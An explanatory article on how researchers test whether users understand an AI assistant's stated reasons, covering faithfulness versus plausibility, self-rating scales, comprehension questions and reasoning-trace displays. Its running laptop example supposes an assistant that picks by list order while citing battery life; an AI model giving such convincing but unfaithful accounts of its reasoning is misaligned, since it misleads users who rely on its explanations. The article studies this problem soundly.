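# Measuring whether users understand an AI assistant's stated reasons

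## What it means to understand an assistant's stated reasons

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that learned to generate text from a great deal of existing text. Most assistants can also give reasons for an answer, such as why they recommend one laptop over another, why a contract clause looks risky, or why a rash is probably harmless. People use these reasons to decide whether to act on the answer, so it matters whether they understand them. Researchers test this by asking users to rate their own understanding, answer questions about the text, predict what the assistant would answer in another case, or pick out the steps that led to the answer.

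A user can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, partly because "understand" covers several abilities and partly because the assistant's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

### The reasons a user sees

The stated basis of an answer is the set of reasons or sources that an assistant presents for it, in any form. Often it is a self-explanation, the model's own account, in ordinary language, of why it gave the answer. Older explanation methods typically highlighted the input words that influenced a prediction, whereas a self-explanation reads like something a colleague might write. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that this format alone creates a strong impression of transparency.

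Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. How much of it users see depends on the product. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compares seven providers as of March 2026. The user interfaces of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself, while those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary, meaning a text that the provider controls and that does not reproduce the trace word for word. Anthropic tells developers that they never receive the raw trace, and that a setting determines whether they receive the summary. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the default for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, is to omit the text, so an application built on that model has no reasoning to show unless its developer requests it. When users do see a summary, it might leave out the step in the trace that mattered.

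The remaining common form of stated reason is a cited source. The user can open the link and check whether the page supports the claim, but this doesn't show whether the page led the model to the claim. A model could arrive at an answer from its training and attach a fitting link afterwards.

### Stated basis and actual basis

The actual basis of an answer is the features of the input and the steps of computation that determined it. An engineer may want the detail of the steps inside the model, but a shopper or a patient usually needs to know only which features of the request determined the answer.

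Faithfulness is how closely the stated basis matches the actual basis. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two and urged them to define and evaluate faithfulness separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the two terms in much the same sense six years later.

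An explanation can seem reasonable without reflecting how a decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that makes a decision and a second component that writes a justification for it. The component is trained on justifications that people wrote, so it learns to produce text a person would find reasonable, but nothing in that training ties the text to the decision. An assistant's self-explanation comes from the same model as its answer, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the model generates the explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its prediction. Their objection is an argument rather than a measurement, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations do help to predict what models will do, although some are highly misleading.

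Neither plausibility nor faithfulness has much to do with whether the answer is right. A model can give a wrong answer and faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind it, which gives a reader a fair chance of catching the error. The dangerous combination is high plausibility with low faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of the two properties.

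People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. When researchers ask users to rate an explanation's quality, the ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanation seems.

The other warning is that better user decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works.

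They also want faithfulness judged on a scale rather than as a strict yes or no, so that an explanation can count as faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some input. Under a yes-or-no standard, every explanation would therefore be unfaithful.

### Three things "the user understands" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a shopper pastes the specifications of laptops A and B, in that order, into an assistant and asks which to buy. The assistant recommends A "because of its battery life". A's battery does last longer, 14 hours against 10, but the assistant favours whichever laptop is listed first. If the shopper had pasted B first, the assistant would have recommended B, perhaps mentioning its lighter weight.

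The stated basis here is battery life, but the actual basis is position in the list. The explanation is plausible, since battery life is a good reason to buy a laptop, but it is unfaithful. It contains no false statement about either laptop, so a shopper who looks up the battery figures, or follows a link to a review that confirms them, will find no error.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition on which a person understands something if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. Under this definition, evaluators have to specify an ability before they can test for understanding. For an assistant's stated reasons, the candidates are knowing the content of the explanation, knowing what it implies for the assistant's other answers, and knowing what produced the answer. Testing each ability requires a different question.

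| What the user knows | A question that tests it | A careful reader's answer | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the explanation | What reason did the assistant give for recommending laptop A? | Battery life | Battery life |
| What the explanation implies for other answers | Suppose B had the longer battery life and A still came first in the list. Which would the assistant recommend? | Laptop B | Laptop B, going by the explanation; laptop A, going by the assistant's behaviour |
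| What produced the answer | Which of these decided the recommendation: battery life, price, weight, or order in the list? | Battery life | Order in the list |

The question about the assistant's reason is a **content question**, meaning that a reader can find the correct answer in the explanation itself. A shopper who skimmed the explanation and remembers something about price will fail it. An attentive reader will pass even if the explanation is entirely made up, because the scoring doesn't check answers against the assistant's behaviour.

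A user can pass a test of understanding with only a shallow grasp of the assistant's reasons. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates "knowing that" from "knowing how" to do or decide something, and allows for shallow and deep degrees of both. A shopper can know that the assistant named battery life as a reason but not know how to use that fact, for instance to judge whether mentioning a desk job with a power socket would change the advice.

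Asking what the assistant would recommend if laptop B had the better battery is a prediction test, and the altered pair of laptops is its follow-up case. A careful reader reasons that battery life decides the recommendation, so the assistant will now pick B. That reader has understood the explanation correctly, but the prediction is wrong because A still comes first.

A text answer key marks a response as correct if it follows from the explanation, while a behaviour answer key marks it as correct if it matches what the assistant actually does. A reader who correctly follows an inaccurate explanation can pass under the first key and fail under the second, so two studies could ask the same people the same question and report opposite results.

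The choice of follow-up cases also affects the score. Suppose the examiner uses the behaviour answer key, but in every case the laptop with the better battery is also listed first. A reader who believes the assistant chooses by battery life will then predict every choice correctly, even though the assistant is picking the first laptop in the list. This reader's score will always equal the share of cases in which the first laptop has the longer-lasting battery, so nine such cases out of ten give 90%, and none give zero. A reader can therefore score highly on a badly chosen set while holding a completely mistaken belief. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises a more philosophical version of this concern, that someone can replicate what a system does without understanding the underlying phenomenon.

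An explanation also leaves some questions open. If an assistant recommends a laptop "because of its battery life", it hasn't said how it weighs battery life against price. A shopper who concludes that it would choose the longer-lasting laptop at twice the cost has assumed that weighting himself. According to *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), understanding an explanation includes recognising what it leaves unspecified as well as grasping what it conveys. In the paper's example, a reader correctly sees which features counted most in a prediction, but wrongly infers that raising a feature with a negative contribution would improve the outcome. For some follow-up cases, then, the best answer based on the text is "cannot tell", and a test that forces a choice between A and B cannot record that answer.

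Even a careful reader cannot tell what decided the recommendation, because the explanation contains nothing about the order of the list. To find out whether the order mattered, the shopper would have to swap the two laptops and ask again, preferably several times, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input.

This failure comes from the assistant's behaviour, not from the reader. If the assistant really had decided on battery life, the same reader, given the same sentence, would have passed all three questions. Conversely, a suspicious shopper who ignores the explanation and guesses "probably just the first one" gets full marks for the cause without having learned anything from the stated reason. A low score on this question can mean an inattentive user or an unfaithful explanation, and we can't tell which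 from the score alone.

Asking users about the cause is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgement to assess faithfulness, provided that researchers establish the correct answer without relying on users' judgement. They do this by experimenting on the assistant, for example by changing the order and holding the specifications fixed, and then compare users' beliefs with the result.

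An answer key with only one right answer can still be too crude. Suppose an assistant chooses between two laptops and picks the first unless the second's battery lasts at least five hours longer. Battery life has some influence on the choice, so the explanation "because of its battery life" is partly faithful, and it is not obvious how to mark a reader who names battery life as the cause.

### Where the tests come from

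Scoring explanations by what people can do with them predates today's assistants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but noted that there was little agreement on how to check it. Researchers either inferred that a system must be somehow interpretable because it was useful in an application, or declared a class of models interpretable and optimised within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

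They proposed three levels of evaluation instead. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a formal stand-in, for instance how few features a model relies on. This method is only as good as the earlier work with people that justified the stand-in.

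Most of the tests in the laptop example come from the human-grounded level, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three tasks. In the first, people choose the better of two explanations, which tests what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The shopper, for example, must predict which laptop the assistant will recommend, even if another is the better buy. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Our careful reader would say that laptop B needed a better battery, but moving B to the top of the list would have changed the recommendation.

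A second line of work comes from psychologists who study how people understand machines. Their central concept is the mental model, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe as basically a user's understanding of the AI system. They distinguish this from explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand. They list about a dozen methods for studying mental models, including thinking aloud during a task, explaining the system back to the researcher, finding planted errors in an explanation, and predicting what the system will do. They like prediction because it is quick, but want users to add a confidence rating and a written justification. In the laptop case, the justification would reveal when a reader predicts correctly but thinks the battery was the reason. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in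 Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, also recommend pairing predictions with interviews.

A user can be confident in a detailed mental model that is wrong, so judging understanding requires a standard to compare the model with. *How to Answer Why* (2020) uses the "physical model", which is how the system actually works, and treats an explanation as successful if it brings the mental model closer to it. The laptop question about the cause is a specific case of this comparison.

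Researchers have paid much less attention to whether users understand an explanation than to whether they understand the model it describes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies, and classed eight as measuring understanding of the explanation and 25 as testing understanding of the model. In 22 of the papers, some of which also reported objective tests, researchers asked users how well they thought they had understood. Xuan and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that success at simulating a model does not directly establish that a user has read its explanation correctly.

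## Asking users whether they understood

The simplest way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to ask them. This takes seconds and needs no answer key, and the same question works for a one-line reason or a long reasoning trace. In the laptop example, a researcher might ask the shopper how much he agrees with the statement "I understand why the assistant recommended laptop A". He has just read that battery life was the reason, so he will probably agree strongly, even though battery life did not decide the recommendation. He would agree just as strongly if it had, because he would have read the same sentence.

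### What the scales ask

Most researchers use a Likert scale, a statement followed by five or seven numbered options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements for their Explanation Satisfaction Scale. One says that the user understands the explanation of how the tool works. Others say that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells the user how to use the tool, or lets the user judge when to trust it. Only one of the nine is directly about understanding, so a user who understood every word but wanted more detail would score lower.

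To check the draft, Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers mark each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, because it was the only one where agreement counted against the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also checked the draft with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.86. Alpha is high when answers to the different statements rise and fall together, which would also happen if all the statements measured how much people liked the tool.

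In the second check, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This gap was large, but with so few raters it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. People can evidently give a visibly poor explanation a lower rating, but Hoffman and colleagues didn't test how they would rate a fluent explanation that was false.

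Researchers usually average several statements into one score. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured "explanatory power" by averaging three answers on a 7-point scale: whether the explanations helped the user understand the scenarios, whether the scenarios would have been harder without them, and whether they gave insight useful for future scenarios. Averaging reduces the effect of one careless answer, but not of an error that affects all three, such as a user's mistaken belief that they have understood.

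A score of 6 out of 7 shows only that the user tends to agree with the statements, not that they understood six sevenths of the explanation. Another user who understood just as much may habitually choose 4. Comparisons are safer when the same person rates two explanations, or when researchers randomly assign people to see one or the other.

### Higher ratings without a test

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 participants seven charts, each explaining the output of a prediction model, for uses such as assessing credit risk and finding defects in circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text explanation that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the chart and some background information. The study compared participants' ratings with and without the text on two statements, one about understanding ("I understand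 how the model works") and one about trust in the model's prediction.

Average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their perceived understanding rose about as much, by 0.38 points.

This is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood more. We don't know whether they actually understood more, because nobody tested their understanding, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure mental models objectively. A text with an incorrect interpretation of the chart might also have raised the ratings.

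Some of the study's other results make it plausible that participants were simply agreeing when they said they understood. Each explanation had six short parts, yet participants spent only about 5% longer on pages that included one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations may have saved them time working out the chart, or they may have skimmed the text. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful also gave higher understanding ratings overall, but their ratings rose no more than other people's when an explanation appeared, so some people may simply give high ratings to everything.

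The texts also did more than explain, because the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements. The text for the circuit-board chart, for example, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That sentence could increase a reader's trust in the system without improving their understanding of how it works.

### Ratings beside a test

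Shymanski and colleagues gave participants a test as well as a questionnaire. The task was to choose the age at which a person should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, given details such as lifespan and marital status. They recruited 189 people in the United States, very few of whom claimed to be experts, and split them into three equal groups. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one.

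One group got no explanation. A second got placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information, for instance that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third got actionable explanations, for instance that this person will live long and should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without explanations.

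On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The placebic group did about as well as the group without explanations, and the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. The actionable group also earned larger accuracy bonuses than the group without explanations, although the difference in average error between those two groups wasn't significant.

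Participants were nevertheless equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on the 7-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is no substitute for a test. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because two of the three satisfaction statements were about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it. The explanatory power statements come closer to being about understanding, but their result was inconclusive because the two groups' ratings were neither significantly different nor close enough to count as equivalent.

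Participants who made smaller errors on the test did tend to rate the explanations' explanatory power higher (the correlation between rating and error size was −0.32). But they saw their error and bonus after every scenario, before they filled in the questionnaire, so those who had earned good bonuses may have credited the explanations, whichever kind they were. The correlation therefore may not show that users know when they have understood.

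*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared perception and performance more directly, by measuring the same abilities both ways. One kind of explanation it covered, the Shapley explanation, gives each input feature a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. The paper reports that people thought they could act on such explanations but could not anticipate what would happen if a feature changed, because the explanation contained nothing about alternative values. They also overestimated how well they could generalise from the explanations to other cases.

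### Explanations that hide a defect

For a deployed assistant, it matters whether an explanation helps users notice what the system can't do. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI systems that answered questions about pictures. For half the items, the researchers removed the colour from the picture before the system received it. Participants always saw the full-colour version and didn't know about the change. The system answered every item correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale.

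Eighty people saw only the system's answers, and another 80 also saw its explanations. Everyone rated the system from 1 to 5 on how well it recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The researchers expected the explanations to show that the system could not see colour, so that people who read them would rate its colour recognition no higher than people who didn't.

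The explanations had the opposite effect. For greyscale items, average ratings of colour recognition ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 across the systems when people saw only answers, and from 1.93 to 2.36 when they saw explanations too. Ratings of every other ability also rose. This could happen because a system can guess a colour from the question or the surroundings, and its explanation then reads as though it had seen the colour. For example, when asked what season a picture showed, a system that had received no colour answered fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

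The ratings stayed low in absolute terms because people could see that the answers were wrong. Sieker and colleagues also tested only small, specialised models and deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. But the explanations made people's picture of the system less accurate even though the defect was very easy to spot.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists found a similar overconfidence long before anyone looked for it in users of AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items. Participants then wrote a step-by-step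 causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

People rated their own understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found it in novices and experts.

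Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list several reasons psychologists have proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name the main parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. They also find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how much theirs leaves out. They don't have this difficulty with a fact such as a national capital, which they can either name or not. Most people also rarely practise explaining complex things.

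Another possibility is that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not about radio waves. A user who rates "I understand how the assistant works" may likewise be thinking of how to get a useful answer out of it. Ratings then depend on the wording, and they fall when the statement is clearly about the mechanism.

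Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Non-technical participants played private lenders on a fictional platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading in a table showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction, as measured by Shapley values. Forty people took part with a moderator, and another 107 took part online without one.

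Each shaded row explained one prediction, and participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. The model combined seven facts in ways that could make a bad credit record matter a great deal for one borrower and little for another. Someone who sees that a bad record raised one borrower's risk may wrongly assume that it raises everyone's risk by the same amount.

Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding before and after testing it. The ratings fell once participants had to use what they had understood, and the researchers concluded that non-technical users overestimate their understanding when they rely on these explanations. Most questionnaires collect only the first rating. Truss and colleagues' single statement is a rating of this kind, and some of their charts also displayed Shapley values, so some of their 0.35-point gain might disappear if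 participants had to predict what the models would do.

The shopper's confidence could fall in the same way if someone asked him whether the assistant would still choose laptop A at twice the price.

A fall in the rating shows only that the user's opinion of their own understanding changed. An unusually hard examination could make someone who had understood the explanation well lose confidence, and the second rating would then be less accurate than the first. Researchers need the examination results to know which rating was more accurate. Asking for the rating after the examination is still an easy improvement, because people have by then at least tried to use what they think they know.

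People with little knowledge of AI may need this most. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports a study in which novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. Most users of an assistant are novices in this sense. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that access to an assistant could add to the problem, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

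### Explanations that lower self-ratings

Self-ratings can also be too low. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) describe earlier research on "white-box" explanations, which show people a model's inner workings. These explanations could improve people's understanding when tested, but could also overwhelm non-experts and lower their ratings of their own understanding. A company that chose between explanations by user ratings alone could therefore discard the one that taught people more.

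The evidence for this is mixed. Rong and colleagues report that white-box explanations raised objective understanding but had no significant effect on subjective understanding, which would make the ratings uninformative rather than misleading. A later study of similar explanations, which Schmude and colleagues also describe, found the opposite effect. Its researchers attributed the difference to the subject matter, since the earlier study concerned student admissions and theirs concerned finance.

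This may be partly because a detailed explanation shows readers more of what they don't understand. *Information That Matters*, another study by the same group, draws on the idea that explanations help people by making them notice gaps in their understanding. A person can fill a gap, leave it to somebody else, or decide that it doesn't matter. A short explanation such as "because of its battery life" exposes few gaps. If the assistant instead listed the weight it gave to battery life, price and screen size, the shopper would know more, but he might also realise that he doesn't know where the weights came from, and rate his understanding a 4 instead of a 6.

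In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people who had to decide whether to adopt either an employment prediction system or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants asked questions and received spoken explanations. These didn't reliably make them more cautious, and their confidence rose. Yet they had difficulty judging their own understanding, and some tried to leave the understanding to others. An explanation can therefore raise or lower a self-rating, and without a test the researcher can't tell whether the change is justified.

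### Rating "faithfulness"

Some questionnaires ask users to rate an explanation's faithfulness. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked users to rate the faithfulness of four kinds of reasoning text. All of them accompanied answers to questions about which facts in a person's life overlapped in time. The first kind was the raw reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1. The second and third were summaries and after-the-fact explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those traces. A program produced the fourth by extracting the relevant facts from the passage, so it was correct by construction.

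The researchers recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and rated statements about them from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated how mentally demanding the task had been.

| What people rated (median, 1 to 5) | DeepSeek-R1 traces | Summaries | After-the-fact explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
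| There were no major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each kind of text. Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, which people rated lowest, gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program-built traces, which people generally rated highest, were among the least useful for training. The researchers conclude that developers should treat traces as training material and write separate explanations for users. But this mismatch is weak evidence about whether the ratings are accurate, because a text can be excellent training material and still be hard for a person to follow.

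No one checked the ratings against a test of understanding. For example, readers rated a statement about whether they could anticipate the next steps of the reasoning, but the researchers didn't stop the text halfway and ask them what came next.

The second and third rows of the table are the "faithfulness" ratings. Bhambri and colleagues define the term as alignment with the given facts, which a reader can judge by comparing the reasoning with the passage. This is reasonable to measure, but it differs from faithfulness in the sense of matching what produced the answer. The laptop explanation would rate well on alignment with the facts, although it is unfaithful in the second sense.

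People gave the program-built traces the highest faithfulness ratings, and a median of 4.86 for having helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. Yet a program had put these traces together from the passage, so they were not a record of any model's reasoning. The raters liked a clear argument that led to the answer, which made the traces plausible but not faithful.

A more careful statement, such as "the explanation shows how the assistant really reached its answer", would still break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgement to assess faithfulness, because the user would still see only the request, the answer and the explanation. Sarkar (2024) raises much the same objection to self-explanations as Herrewijnen and colleagues do, and proposes calling such explanations "exoplanations" to show that they come from outside the process that produced the answer.

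### What ratings are good for

Users are the right people to ask about their own experience, as in the mental demand ratings in the table. Readers of raw DeepSeek-R1 traces found the task far more demanding than readers of the program-built ones did, and they reported more frustration. This matters to a company deciding whether to show users a full trace, because people who find a text exhausting may stop reading it. The company could also ask users directly whether they would open the reasoning again.

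Low ratings can also point to text or formats that confuse people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants reported how well they understood each part of the interface. They reported similar understanding of the loan information whichever kind of explanation they saw. But those who saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different outcome, reported understanding the explanation less well than those who saw which features mattered. Six participants still described the counterfactual explanations as helpful and easy to read. A designer could use these results to decide which part of the screen to look at first, and then ask users what they took it to mean.

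## Asking users what the explanation says

A researcher who doubts the shopper's rating of his own understanding can ask the shopper what reason the assistant gave. This is a content question, so the researcher can mark the answer without running any experiments on the assistant. As in a school reading test, people guess, and they fill gaps in the text with what they already believe.

### What different questions detect

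A fact question is about one item from the text, such as the reason the assistant gave. It identifies people who skipped the explanation or have forgotten it, but a person who remembers only the words "battery life" will pass.

For a longer text like a reasoning trace, the researcher can ask users to find a particular step, such as the line where the model first reaches its answer. This identifies users who know what the trace is about but lost track of the argument. Summarizing the trace is harder because users have to decide what mattered. Someone who followed every line may still be unable to describe the overall plan.

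Asking users to explain something in their own words can also uncover mistakes that the researcher didn't expect. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, found one while designing FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a job-matching program treats different groups. The dashboard combines four fairness measures into one weighted score, and one interviewee took a score of 77% to mean that the program treats 77 out of 100 people fairly. A multiple-choice question would have caught this mistake only if the researchers had thought to list it as an option.

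Researchers also have to decide whether users can look at the explanation while they answer. Two of the five people in those interviews said the dashboard had seemed clear while they were using it, but they found the questions difficult once they could no longer see it. Their wrong answers might reflect poor memory rather than poor understanding. An assistant's explanation usually stays on the screen, so it makes more sense to leave it in view during the questions.

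### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but they tend to overstate understanding. Users who know nothing will pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and others may recognise an answer they couldn't have produced.

Verheyden and colleagues could check this because they asked 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers about the impact ratio in both formats. This ratio is the rate at which one group receives job suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group. Participants first chose the meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from four options or "I don't know". They then explained the impact ratio in their own words, with the first question still in view.

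Before using the dashboard for any tasks, 40 of the 70 participants chose the correct option. Of those 40, 16 scored zero for their own explanation, even though the options mentioned that the ratio compares groups and repeating that would have earned half the marks. Some of them had probably guessed. Four people wrote in the open question that they didn't know what the ratio was, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" a moment earlier.

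The two formats also disagreed in the other direction. Of the 30 people who missed the multiple-choice question, 11 got full marks for their explanation. This may be because the multiple-choice question required them to interpret a particular number, while the open question accepted a general description. Overall, 57% passed the multiple-choice question and 41% explained the idea fully, but the 16-point difference is not a reliable measure of guessing.

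To mark free-text answers consistently, researchers use a rubric, which lists the points a good answer contains. When asked what a 78% fairness score means, participants earned half a mark for each of four points: that the score indicates overall fairness, that higher is better, that it includes all four measures, and that it depends on their weights. They lost half a mark for incorrect information. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the open answers and agreed substantially (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then marked the rest.

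People can lose marks on a rubric because of how they write. Some participants gave very short answers, such as "because it is very clear". Others wrote insightful answers elsewhere but lost marks because they were unsure and left a question unexplained. Researchers can't always tell whether a person didn't understand, made little effort, or was too unsure to answer.

### What users of the fairness tool missed

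The full questionnaire had nine items, six of them open-ended, worth 12.5 points in total. Fact questions made up 16% of the points, questions about what the dashboard would show if the situation changed 36%, and explanations in the user's own words 48%. Verheyden and colleagues gave it to participants after a tutorial and again after about 15 minutes of tasks with the dashboard. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a small but statistically significant gain.

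Most participants had therefore missed more than half of what the questions covered, yet 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the program treated worst on an attribute they chose. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically by naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). Questionnaire scores didn't predict who would succeed at this task, probably because the dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups prominently, so users can find the answer without knowing what the scores measure.

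Self-ratings were also a poor measure of understanding here. They correlated at only 0.26 with questionnaire scores, but at 0.51 with how comfortable people said they already were with fairness measures.

### Finding the steps in a reasoning trace

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used content questions to test whether a better layout helps people follow a reasoning trace. In the ReTrace system, a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarizes each one. The system displays the phases either as expandable blocks or along a timeline, and users can click through to the original text.

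Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering, each worked through three DeepSeek-R1 traces: one for a sum, one for a question about a historical passage, and one for a logic puzzle. They saw one trace as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline, in varying order, and could look at each trace while they answered questions.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
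| Median quality of summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who marked at least one step as redundant (of 18) | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Median error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median workload (lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Felder and colleagues conclude that both layouts improved comprehension, but their evidence for reduced effort is better. Workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with plain text, and participants rated the timeline significantly easier to use than plain text. The researchers found no significant difference in the summaries participants wrote. Participants who used the layouts could see Gemini's summaries, so they could write a good summary by rephrasing those. They were also much better at estimating how much of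 the trace was checking, because both layouts displayed that share.

The question about confidence has no such shortcut, and the timeline did worse than plain text on it. But the answer key for this question is debatable. Four people using the layouts chose a much earlier step than the one in the key, in the phase where the model first worked out a solution. One participant remarked that the model had already solved the problem by the end of that phase in all three traces. Someone who takes "became confident" to mean "had the answer" could follow the trace perfectly and still get the question wrong.

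The item on redundant steps is hard to interpret for a different reason. Felder and colleagues report how many people marked a step as redundant but not whether they were right. Checking made up 88% of the steps in one trace and 65% in another, so both traces had many steps that people could reasonably mark.

### Reading too much into an explanation

All the questions so far can be answered from the text, so they don't test whether a reader who understood it then drew a conclusion it doesn't support. The shopper makes this mistake if he reads that the assistant chose laptop A for its battery life and treats that reason as a general rule, deciding that the assistant always favours laptops with long battery life.

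Xuan and colleagues saw this in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no formal training in machine learning. Each interviewee saw three explanations of why a model had given a low score to Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit. One was a curve showing how Alex's score would change if a single fact about him changed. The interviewees read the curves correctly, but all nine assumed that the same trends would hold for other applicants. All nine also tried to work out which facts had mattered most to Alex's current score, using a rule they had made up for reading this from the shape of the curves, which don't contain that information.

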